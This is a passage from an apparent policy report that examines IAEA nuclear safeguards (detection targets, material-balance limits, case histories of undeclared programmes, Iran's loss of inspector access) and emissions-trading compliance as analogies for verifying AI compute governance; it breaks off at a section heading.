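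Enrichment plants contain secret equipment, so inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls only a limited number of times, but at short notice. By contrast, the standard agreement allows continuous inspection at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium, with inspectors or their instruments following the main operations as they happen.

### The design targets

The agency plans its safeguards around an amount of material and a time. The amount, called the significant quantity, allows for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so it differs from the critical mass, the least that can sustain a chain reaction. The time depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The amounts and conversion times in the table below come from the current glossary, and the last column gives the agency's long-standing goals for how soon it should detect a diversion.

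| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes if natural, 20 tonnes if depleted) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

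For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that had prepared everything else in advance could take plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection and have finished weapon parts before the next one. The conversion times assume this preparation, with every facility built and every process tested, and exclude transport and final assembly, so a real state might need longer. Even so, there is little or no margin for the most dangerous materials. The agency also takes time to report its findings, usually sending the state a preliminary first statement within 60 days of an inspection.

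The third planning number is the detection probability. Inspectors commonly choose a sample size that gives a low (20 percent), medium (50 percent) or high (90 percent) chance of including at least one defective item. The IAEA warns that the detection probability it achieves can be lower, because the instrument must also detect the defect. Suppose ten items are defective, inspectors plan for 90 percent, and the instrument detects 70 percent of the defective items it measures. The actual chance of detection is then 79 percent. If a single defective item accounted for a whole significant quantity, the chance would be 63 percent.

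These figures are planning targets, so a 90 percent target doesn't mean that the agency has caught nine of every ten diversions. In internal reviews of its effectiveness, the agency checks whether inspectors carried out the planned activities well enough to meet the objectives. This measures how much of the plan they completed, and the result would be the same even if a skilled cheat had evaded detection. The agency calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

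The targets also assume that inspectors can get in. In Iran, the agency cancelled a check at a declared enrichment plant in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and was still asking for access in February 2026. Iran replied that month that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable" under the threat of further attack (IAEA, 2026). Once access stops, the planned detection probability no longer applies, although other governments can treat the refusal itself as a signal and respond to it.

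### What inspectors do in a year

The agency carried out about 3,000 verification activities in 2024, or about 2.3 per location. The number of inspections per location is lower, because the total also includes visits to check that a plant matches its declared design and visits under the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to IAEA (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by the end of June 2025, 144 of them with additional protocols.

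The agency's recent annual reports show more than 200,000 significant quantities under safeguards, well over 10,000 days in the field a year (including travel and rest), and a safeguards budget of about €150 million. The budget comes to roughly €50,000 per verification activity because it also pays for laboratories, cameras and analysts at headquarters. Grunewald estimated about $3,000 a visit for chip audits. Chips are easier to count than plutonium is to measure, but the size of the gap suggests that visits may be a small part of an inspection system's cost.

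An average of 2.3 says little about any particular site, because the effort allowed varies enormously. The standard agreement caps routine inspection in person-days, each of which is one inspector on site for up to eight hours. The cap depends on the amount of material in "effective kilograms". For plutonium these are ordinary kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, they are the weight times the square of the enrichment, so 1,000 tonnes enriched to 4 percent count as 1,600. Writing L for the number of effective kilograms, the caps are:

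| Type of site | Yearly cap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small holdings, up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection | A research laboratory |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days | A power reactor |
| Other sites with uranium enriched to 5 percent or less | 100 + 0.4L person-days | 740 for a fuel plant handling 1,000 tonnes at 4 percent |
| Sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium | 30√L person-days, or 450 if that is more | 2,683 for a plant separating 8,000 kg of plutonium |

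The cap would allow more than seven inspectors at the plutonium plant every day of the year. These figures are legal maximums rather than records of actual inspections, but they show how much the agreement lets inspection effort vary with the nuclear material at a site. A regulator that visited each data centre twice a year to match the average would be copying a rate that applies to hardly any nuclear site.

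The average also leaves out much of the nuclear industry. The five states recognised as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which facilities to offer for inspection, and the agency selects from those. Its conclusions for these states cover only the selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency gives the total number of selected facilities in the five states as ten.

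Some states with little or no nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that leaves the agency almost no means of verification, and it has stopped drawing conclusions about them. By JAEA's count, there were 15 such states in 2024. They are among the 190 states in which the agency reports applying safeguards, so that total includes states it can barely verify.

### Why a large plant cannot balance its books

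Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and separate the plutonium. No one can count plutonium in solution, so the operator measures volumes and concentrations, and each measurement has an error. At the end of a period, the operator compares what the books say should be there with what it finds:

material unaccounted for = (starting inventory + receipts − shipments) − final inventory

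Suppose a plant begins the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,950 kg and finds 310 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 350 kg, so 40 kg is unaccounted for. The missing plutonium may be in pipes and filters, it may never have existed because the plant overestimated what came in, or someone may have taken it. Inspectors can't tell which from the difference alone, but they can check whether 40 kg is more than measurement error would normally produce.

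For a plant of this type, the agency expects a standard deviation of about 1 percent when the operator closes the balance. With 8,000 kg passing through in a year, that is 80 kg, and a difference of 40 kg is unremarkable. To find the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect, they first need an alarm level. If errors follow the normal curve and the inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would push the difference above that level only half the time, since the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to add to it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations:

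2 × 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. A loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, would raise the alarm about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than no loss. The agency generally uses a stricter false alarm rate, such as 1 percent, which raises the loss needed for 95 percent detection to 318 kg. To detect 8 kg with the original detection and false alarm probabilities, the plant would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of its throughput.

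Other bulk plants measure more accurately or handle less sensitive material. The percentages in the next table are the expected values the agency set in the 1970s from operating experience, but the yearly amounts are invented.

| Plant | Material a year | Expected error | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium reprocessing | 8,000 kg plutonium | 1% | 263 kg | 33 |
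| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 4,000 kg plutonium | 0.5% | 66 kg | 8 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 40,000 kg uranium-235 | 0.3% | 395 kg | 5 |
| Uranium enrichment | 40,000 kg uranium-235 | 0.2% | 263 kg | 3.5 |

An operator can exploit this limit without falsifying any records, by removing some plutonium, reporting the difference honestly and letting others attribute it to measurement error. If the operator instead takes material from a drum and leaves the books unchanged, an inspector can detect the false record by measuring the drum. A regulator adding up FLOP would also have to allow for measurement error, unlike one counting individual chips.

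Closing the balance more often helps detect a sudden theft. If the plant in the example could close it every month with the same percentage error, the monthly standard deviation would be 6.7 kg and a loss of 22 kg in a month would be detectable. But twelve tests a year at a 5 percent false alarm rate produce at least one false alarm in 46 percent of years. Keeping the yearly false alarm rate at 5 percent raises the detectable monthly loss to about 28 kg. The operator would also have to estimate what is in its tanks and pipes while the plant is running, which adds error.

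Monthly balances may not help at all in detecting a slow theft. Random errors partly cancel out over many measurements, but systematic errors do not, such as those from a badly calibrated tank gauge that always reads 1 percent too high. If the error is the same each month and the theft is spread evenly over the year, the loss and the uncertainty shrink together in each monthly balance, so it is no more likely than an annual balance to detect the theft. Adding up several years of balances helps little. Even if each year's error were independent of the last, it would take more than a thousand years to reach a 95 percent chance of detecting a plant's loss of one significant quantity a year.

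### Miller's criticism and the agency's reply

Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this point in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990), written for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that opposed commercial use of plutonium. He calculated that the smallest loss accounting could detect at a large reprocessing plant was more than 30 significant quantities, and concluded that accounting could not meet the agency's goal of detecting the loss of one. He criticised the practice of judging large plants by what their accounts could achieve rather than by how much plutonium a bomb needs.

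The agency has responded that accounting is only one layer of its safeguards. Thick walls surround the plutonium, and cameras and radiation detectors can monitor the few routes out. Sensors in the tanks record levels and flows, so inspectors can compare the plant's operation with what the operator has declared. Approximate material balances can also be calculated while the plant is running. A thief who took less than the accounting error would still have to get the material past the other safeguards.

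Japan's fuel plants at Rokkasho are the main place where the agency has tried to build in all of this from the start. The reprocessing plant there is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, the amount in the example. In a statement to the agency's board on its safeguards report for 2025, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) highlighted the laboratory that Japan and the agency run together at the site. It also mentioned instruments at the neighbouring fuel fabrication plant that take measurements without an inspector present and transmit the data remotely.

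The reply is partly convincing, because an operator has to defeat the cameras, sensors and walls as well as the accounts. But it relies on judgment rather than a calculated probability. An annual balance has a 6 percent chance of flagging an 8 kg loss, while no comparable public figure exists for the other layers combined. Multiplying the layers' separate chances of failure would be valid only if they failed independently, and they may not, because the same operator runs the plant that contains them all. The IAEA describes the chance of detecting a diversion hidden in measurement error as low when the error is large.

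### The leak at THORP

An accident at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, showed how such layers work when a large amount of plutonium goes missing. The plant dissolved spent fuel and piped the solution through a sealed concrete cell. One pipe probably began to leak in the summer of 2004 and broke completely in January 2005. Staff found the leak with a camera that April, after about 83 cubic metres of solution had run onto the floor of the cell. The solution contained roughly 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities).

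The loss had gone on for about nine months despite warning signs. Liquid samples from the cell's sump contained uranium, but staff did not follow them up. The instrument that should have shown the sump filling was unreliable. The plant's material accountants finally prompted the camera search, because more material was entering that part of the plant than was coming out. British investigators blamed a design fault for the broken pipe and a complacent culture for the delay. A court later fined the operator £500,000.

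The physical barrier worked, since none of the solution left the cell. This supports the agency's argument that plutonium is hard to remove from such a plant. The process instruments performed much worse. Material accounting, the layer Miller had criticised, raised the alarm, even though the loss was below the 263 kg in the worked example. An annual balance at the plant in that example would flag a loss of 160 kg about 64 percent of the time.

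THORP is a single, unusual case, so the delay there cannot be used to estimate how long a diversion would go undetected. No one was trying to hide the loss, which should have made it easier to find, but the staff were not looking for a thief, and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, had the main inspection role rather than the IAEA. The delay does show that a model which assigns a probability to each sensor should also include the chance that somebody acts on the reading, because for months at THORP the staff's response was less reliable than the sensors.

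### From fixed criteria to state-level planning

Between 1988 and 1995, the agency wrote Safeguards Criteria that set how often inspectors should visit each type of plant and how thoroughly they should check it. The criteria applied the same rules everywhere and assumed that any state might already be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, regardless of what was known about that state. This approach made inspections easy to plan and audit, and it sent inspectors to the places with the most material. But it did little to find undeclared sites, and the discovery of such sites in the early 1990s pushed the agency to look at each state as a whole.

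Since 1997, states have been able to accept the additional protocol. If the IAEA then finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It may then relax its checks at declared sites. For example, it extended the timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to one year.

A state with 20 power reactors would receive 80 visits a year if inspectors visited each reactor four times. Under reduced arrangements, with one scheduled visit to each reactor and an additional random visit to one in five, it would receive 24 (the share of random visits is invented). Spent fuel that went missing just after a scheduled visit could stay undetected for most of a year, unless a random visit or a camera revealed it. The agency accepts this because a state would also need a plant to extract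 the plutonium, and the agency relies on its wider access to find such a plant. JAEA's summary lists 75 states with the broader conclusion in 2024, 71 of them under these reduced arrangements.

Since 2014, the agency has based new plans for individual states on what it calls the state-level concept. Analysts work out every technically plausible route by which the state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. One such route is to divert spent fuel, extract the plutonium at a declared plant and convert it at a secret one. The analysts set a performance target for the steps along each route, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. They then choose the type and number of inspections that should meet the target. The plan also reflects six factors, including the state's technical abilities, the quality of its accounting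 system, its cooperation with inspectors and the agency's past experience there.

The approach resembles Harrington's scheme for polluting firms, in which a good record earns lighter inspection. But states in the lighter group have accepted broader access in return, whereas Harrington's firms gain the freedom to cheat. The safeguards approach still depends on the broader conclusion being right, because if the agency misjudges a state, it will have cut its checks where it needed them.

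Several governments objected when the agency began to extend the concept to all states. Russia objected most persistently, and others included Argentina, Brazil and Iran. They feared that officials would treat states unequally based on political judgments, or rely on intelligence from rival governments. They also complained that the secretariat was changing the system without a clear mandate from member states.

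The director general responded with reports to the board in 2013 and 2014, stating in the second that the concept gave the agency no new rights and placed no new obligations on states. The IAEA now describes the six factors as objective and the list as exhaustive, and says its analysis of possible routes involves no judgment about a state's intentions. These assurances limit what officials may consider, but officials still have to judge how cooperative a state has been and how much that should count.

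The old criteria had the advantage of letting a state compare its treatment with its neighbour's, but they also let a would-be violator predict the inspections. State-level plans are harder to predict, and the agency keeps both the plans and the yearly inspection schedules confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell what detection probability the agency currently aims for in a given country, or how many inspections it considers enough to reach that probability.

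## How undeclared nuclear programmes were found

Inspectors looking for an undeclared plant have no inventory to check, and often don't know where it is or even that it exists. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but treated hidden stocks and secret production as a separate problem. The detection targets for declared material don't cover hidden stocks or secret production, so the evidence on how these are found comes from case histories.

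### Seven cases

The table lists the best-known cases since 1991. "Outsiders" means anyone beyond the government concerned, including foreign intelligence services. Many of the dates were reconstructed later and could be wrong by a year or more, especially those marked "about".

| Case | Activity began | Outsiders first knew | IAEA confirmed | Source of first lead | Years to first lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
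| Iraq, electromagnetic uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Spring 1991 | July 1991 | Defector | 9 |
| North Korea, undeclared plutonium separation | About 1989 | 1992 | Early 1993 | IAEA samples | 3 |
| Iran, centrifuge programme and Natanz plant | 1985 (programme), about 2000 (plant) | August 2002 at the latest | 2003 | Exile group | 17 or 2 |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 (disputed) | Between 2007 and early 2009 | October 2009 | National intelligence | 1 to 3 |
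| Libya, enrichment programme | Early 1980s (programme), 1997 (centrifuge purchases) | About 2000 | December 2003 | National intelligence | About 18 or 3 |
| South Korea, laser enrichment experiments | 2000 | August 2004 | November 2004 | Self-disclosure | 4.5 |
| Syria, reactor at Dair Alzour | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | May 2011 | National intelligence | 6 |

Iran and Libya each have two delays because research began long before either country built or bought a plant. The cases also differ widely in size. The South Korean scientists enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium, while Iraq was building factories.

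The IAEA sometimes learned of undeclared programmes much later than intelligence services did. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, sold centrifuges to Libya. American and British agents had penetrated his network about three years before Libya gave up its programme, but they kept quiet so that they could follow his other deals. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in September 2007, and IAEA inspectors first reached the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared it. Syria refused further visits, and the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

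### Iraq

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. They always found it in order. In other buildings at the site, Iraqi scientists were developing a way to enrich uranium with large magnets, which bend a beam of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land in a separate collector. The work began soon after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. By 1990, the programme employed thousands of people and Iraq was building production plants at two other sites.

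The inspectors had access to declared material at agreed points but no right to search the other buildings. The agency could in principle demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information to base one on.

Foreign intelligence agencies did little better. Analysts knew that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts, but they missed its effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's study of the campaign.

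Iraq's defeat gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. That spring an Iraqi engineer surrendered to American forces and described the programme. Laboratories also found telltale uranium particles on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage at Tuwaitha. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets out of a military base while guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the programme in July.

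After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize the inspected reactor fuel and make one bomb from it. The bombing stopped this work, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. They learned of the plan only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected.

The inspectors had been right about the declared fuel, and each audit may have had a high chance of detecting a missing fuel rod. But the same visits had almost no chance of detecting the programme in the neighbouring buildings, and inspecting the same rooms every month would not have raised that chance.

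### North Korea

Satellite images had shown North Korea building a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon during the 1980s. When inspections began in May 1992, inspectors therefore knew the location but had to find out what North Korea had done there. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the plutonium, and laboratories worked out its age. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so any that a laboratory finds has built up since then. After t years, the share of plutonium-241 that has decayed is

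1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the proportion that has decayed can be used to estimate how long ago plutonium was separated. About 4.7 percent decays after one year, 9.2 percent after two and 13.5 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have been about the same age. Instead, their ages varied and pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same batch.

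The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, but inspectors needed to examine the waste to find out how much it had made. American satellite pictures showed two likely storage sites, one of them disguised, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders still don't know whether it had hidden a few grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb or two.

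Inspectors could therefore expose a false account of past work within a year if they had access to the room and used a method that the operator had underestimated. Later violators knew about the method. In 2003 Iran delayed inspectors' visit to a workshop in Tehran where it had secretly tested centrifuges, and renovated the building before they arrived. The inspectors still found enriched uranium particles there, but a state that expects sampling has a reason to do secret work somewhere inspectors never visit.

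### Who found out first

Sorting the seven cases by their first lead gives this count:

| Source | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Fordow, Libya, Syria | 3 |
| Defectors and exiles | Iraq, Natanz | 2 |
| Environmental samples | North Korea | 1 |
| Self-disclosure | South Korea | 1 |
| Satellites alone | None | 0 |
| Routine checks of declared material | None | 0 |

Some of these labels are debatable. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz at a press conference in Washington, but American officials may already have known about it, and a foreign service may have supplied the group's information. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced it, apparently because Iran had learned that they knew. In South Korea, IAEA samples from about 1997 contained traces of a plutonium experiment from 1982.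 If that experiment were counted separately, it would be a second case found through samples, with a delay of about 15 years.

Spies, defectors and exiles supplied most of the leads, however the cases are classified. Satellites helped in several cases, usually by letting analysts check a place they already suspected. Inspectors and their samples were much better at confirming leads than at producing them, and in North and South Korea the samples came from sites the agency was already inspecting.

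The agency now combines three streams of information, according to Krawec (2026) in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and reports from other governments. A database gathers open sources twice a day, software ranks them by relevance, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries for their countries. In 2004, papers by Egyptian scientists helped the agency find small undeclared experiments in Egypt. Krawec writes that overlapping methods have historically succeeded in establishing whether a country is secretly developing nuclear weapons. The seven cases support this mainly for the period after somebody had raised the alarm.

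### Other secret plants

These seven cases are a small, well-known selection. *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, lists 253 plants that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two routes to bomb material. The plants were built between 1939 and 2012 and belong to 31 countries. The dataset gives their dates of construction and operation and marks those that may have been built in secret.

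Secret construction is a much broader category than cheating on safeguards. The set starts with the plants of the Second World War, long before any inspectorate existed, and includes countries that had not yet agreed to inspection of all their nuclear material. Argentina, for example, began a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in about 1978 and announced it in 1983. Brazil's navy started secret centrifuge work in about 1979, and the government announced its success in 1987. Neither country was then a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The delays of roughly five and eight years fall within the range of the seven cases, but they ended when the governments disclosed the work themselves.

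A researcher could use the dataset to calculate what share of plants began in secret and how long they took to start operating. To estimate a detection hazard, the researcher would have to add the date outsiders discovered each plant and remove plants that nobody was required to declare.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997, largely in response to Iraq. Besides the usual reports on nuclear material and facilities, the protocol requires a state to declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any place on such a site, which at Tuwaitha would have included the other buildings. They normally have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already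 there for an inspection. They can also take environmental samples.

Outside declared places, inspectors still need a specific location and a question to resolve. The protocol allows sampling across wide areas to look for hidden plants only if the board first approves the method, which it has not done. The technology is also weak. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) found that nobody had deployed a robust system of this kind, and attributed this to high costs, limited detectors, uncertain signals and simple countermeasures. Kemp expected long-term verification to need other methods because of the countermeasures. Two years later, in MIT News' *Explained*, he still described covert weapon programmes as a major unsolved problem.

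South Korea provides the best evidence that the protocol improved detection. It brought the protocol into force in February 2004 and disclosed the laser experiments that August, while preparing its first expanded declaration. The protocol required South Korea to declare more and allowed inspectors to follow up, which probably led it to disclose the experiments sooner.

The evidence from Iran is more mixed. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two suspected sites under the protocol. Iran refused for months, then agreed on 26 August. According to Crisis Group, inspectors took samples at one site soon afterwards and planned to visit the other later in September. Samples from both sites contained uranium particles from human activity. Without the protocol, the agency would have had a weaker claim to enter either site. But it became interested in them after Israeli agents took an archive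 of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018, so the first lead again came from national intelligence.

Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria did not have the protocol in force when they built their secret plants. Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and by its own account began building Fordow in 2007. No large secret enrichment plant has come to light in the 144 countries that have accepted the protocol, but governments choose whether to accept it, and one with a secret plant has good reason not to. The lack of discoveries could mean that the protocol deters cheating, that honest states are the ones that sign it, or that inspectors have missed something. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, or how much the protocol raised the chance of detection.

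### False warnings and missing cases

Intelligence produced most of the leads in the table, but the table contains only leads that proved right. In 2002 and early 2003, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. By 7 March 2003, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived programme. It judged that the tubes were probably for rockets and that documents describing the Niger deal were forgeries. The invasion began two weeks later. An American survey group then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

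Another false alarm came in 1998, when American analysts suspected that North Korea had a secret reactor under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors went there in 1999 and found empty tunnels. Inspections corrected the intelligence in both North Korea and Iraq, although in Iraq this didn't prevent the war. These two false alarms and the three correct leads can't show how often intelligence is wrong, because most warnings of either kind never become public.

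Programmes that nobody has found are also missing from the record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that there are probably few of them, because states often want rivals to know about their weapons, since a secret bomb deters nobody, and because a change of government can expose old secrets. But it also notes that Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons, and that states have reasons to spread false stories about each other's programmes. The argument is also stronger for finished bombs than for a half-built plant, which a government has good reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise say that nobody can fully rule out hidden data centres.

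Nuclear tests are easier to detect than centrifuge plants because an explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the international monitoring network detected all six tests that North Korea announced. The announcements provide a denominator, so six out of six is a real detection rate, at least for explosions of that size. A flash over the southern oceans in 1979 may have been a secret nuclear explosion, but the case remains unsettled.

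Finally, some governments may have decided against a secret programme because they expected discovery, and such successes leave no record. Governments that went ahead were more likely to have thought they could avoid detection, so the seven delays may be longer than those a randomly chosen state would face.

### From delays to a detection hazard

If the detection hazard is constant, a simple estimate of it is the number of discoveries divided by the total time the programmes stayed hidden. With the shorter delays in the table, the seven programmes stayed hidden for a total of 28.5 years, so the hazard is 7/28.5, or about 0.25 a year. With the longer delays, the total is 60.5 years and the hazard is about 0.12 a year.

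Seven cases also leave plenty of room for chance. A standard 95 percent interval runs down to 0.05 with the longer delays and up to 0.46 with the shorter ones. The formula 1 − e^(−mw) turns each hazard into a chance of discovery:

| Hazard per year | Within six months | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.12 | 6% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 22% | 71% |
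| 0.46 | 21% | 37% | 90% |

These figures are for discovery by anyone. For discovery by the IAEA they would be lower, because the agency often learned later.

The largest bias comes from leaving out programmes that are still hidden. Suppose 100 secret programmes began ten years ago, each with a true detection hazard of 0.10 a year. By now outsiders would have found 63 of them, after an average of 4.2 years. A researcher who used only those 63 would estimate a hazard of 0.24, more than twice the true value. The correct calculation would also include the ten years that each of the other 37 has stayed hidden, but outsiders don't know those programmes exist. In the real data, adding one programme that had stayed secret for 30 years would cut the higher estimate from 0.25 to 0.12.

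Other biases work in the opposite direction. Intelligence services may have known about a plant years before they said so, so the true delays may be shorter. Commercial satellites and better sampling have probably also improved detection since the 1980s, so a programme that started today might be found sooner than Iraq's was.

Treating the hazard of discovery as constant is a simplification. A few scientists in a laboratory are hard to notice, but the hazard rises when a state starts digging tunnels and ordering parts abroad. Discoveries also aren't independent, because the penetration of Khan's network exposed more than one of his customers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses the same mathematics for successful covert attempts to build a bomb, while acknowledging that states' real decisions are not independent events. At an average of 0.4 successes per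 decade, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. The discovery range of 0.05 to 0.46 is best read as a rough scale for large state programmes, and the true hazard could lie outside it.

### Iran since June 2025

All these estimates depend on access, and the IAEA has lost most of its access in Iran. The agency withdrew its inspectors after the attacks of June 2025. They returned later that year and, according to IAEA (2025), had visited many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks by November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped.

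IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the director general's June report, lists 22 declared facilities in Iran. Since the February attacks, inspectors had reached only the three at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) gives a Persian text of a later report, dated 13 November. The agency had continued to announce inspections elsewhere, but Iran had allowed none of them. Inspectors had carried out their usual checks at Bushehr in September and October. They can therefore still account for the power plant's fuel, but they cannot check the material closest to weapons grade.

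The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the first attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. At 60 percent enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the diversion of even one significant quantity within a month, but by mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments complained at that month's board meeting that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of seals, cameras and measurements that lets inspectors rely on earlier checks. If inspectors return, they will have to measure whatever is left and reconstruct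 what happened to the rest.

Older gaps in monitoring make a secret plant harder to rule out. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have not seen its centrifuge workshops since then. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, and the IAEA can no longer say how much Iran has of either. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) points out that Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without giving its precise location. Inspectors therefore cannot check this plant, just as they cannot check an undeclared one.

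Satellite images can only partly replace inspections. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency said it could not confirm the purpose without access, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the director general said in October there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. This is some evidence about buildings that a satellite can see, but it reveals very little about a few hundred kilograms of uranium that a truck could move.

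Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement, but three weeks later Donald Trump declared the memorandum over. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not visit the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. The four Western governments on the board reply that no technical obstacle remains.

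The agency has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium, but says it cannot conclude that none was diverted. There were no checks at the bombed plants during the 17 months, so a detection model should not treat that period as a series of checks that found nothing. During that time, the chance of discovering a diversion there depended on satellites, foreign intelligence and people inside Iran who were willing to talk.

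## Compliance records of emissions trading systems

Unlike nuclear inspectors, emissions regulators can publish a compliance rate every year. The rate is nearly always above 90 percent and often above 99, but what it means depends on what the regulators checked.

### The compliance cycle

Most emissions trading systems repeat the same steps every year:

1. The firm monitors its emissions, using a method that the authority has approved in advance.
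2. After the end of the year, it reports the total.
3. Somebody else checks the report. In Europe, this is a private verifier whom the firm hires and pays. In the American systems, the regulator does it.
4. The firm surrenders allowances equal to the reported total, and the regulator cancels them in an electronic registry.
5. If the firm surrenders too few, it pays a penalty for each missing tonne and usually still owes the allowances.

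The cycle checks whether allowances match reported emissions and, separately, whether the report is true. Suppose two power stations each emit 1,000,000 tonnes and surrender 950,000 allowances. Station A reports its emissions correctly, so the registry shows a shortfall of 50,000. Station B reports only 950,000 tonnes, so the registry shows full compliance. Both have left 50,000 tonnes uncovered, but only Station A appears in the statistics as a violator.

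The chance of detecting an open shortfall is close to 100 percent, because a computer can compare every firm's reported emissions with the allowances it surrendered. To catch a firm that underreports its emissions, someone has to question its fuel records, laboratory results or meters. A market in compute permits would have the same two checks.

### Open shortfalls in the European Union

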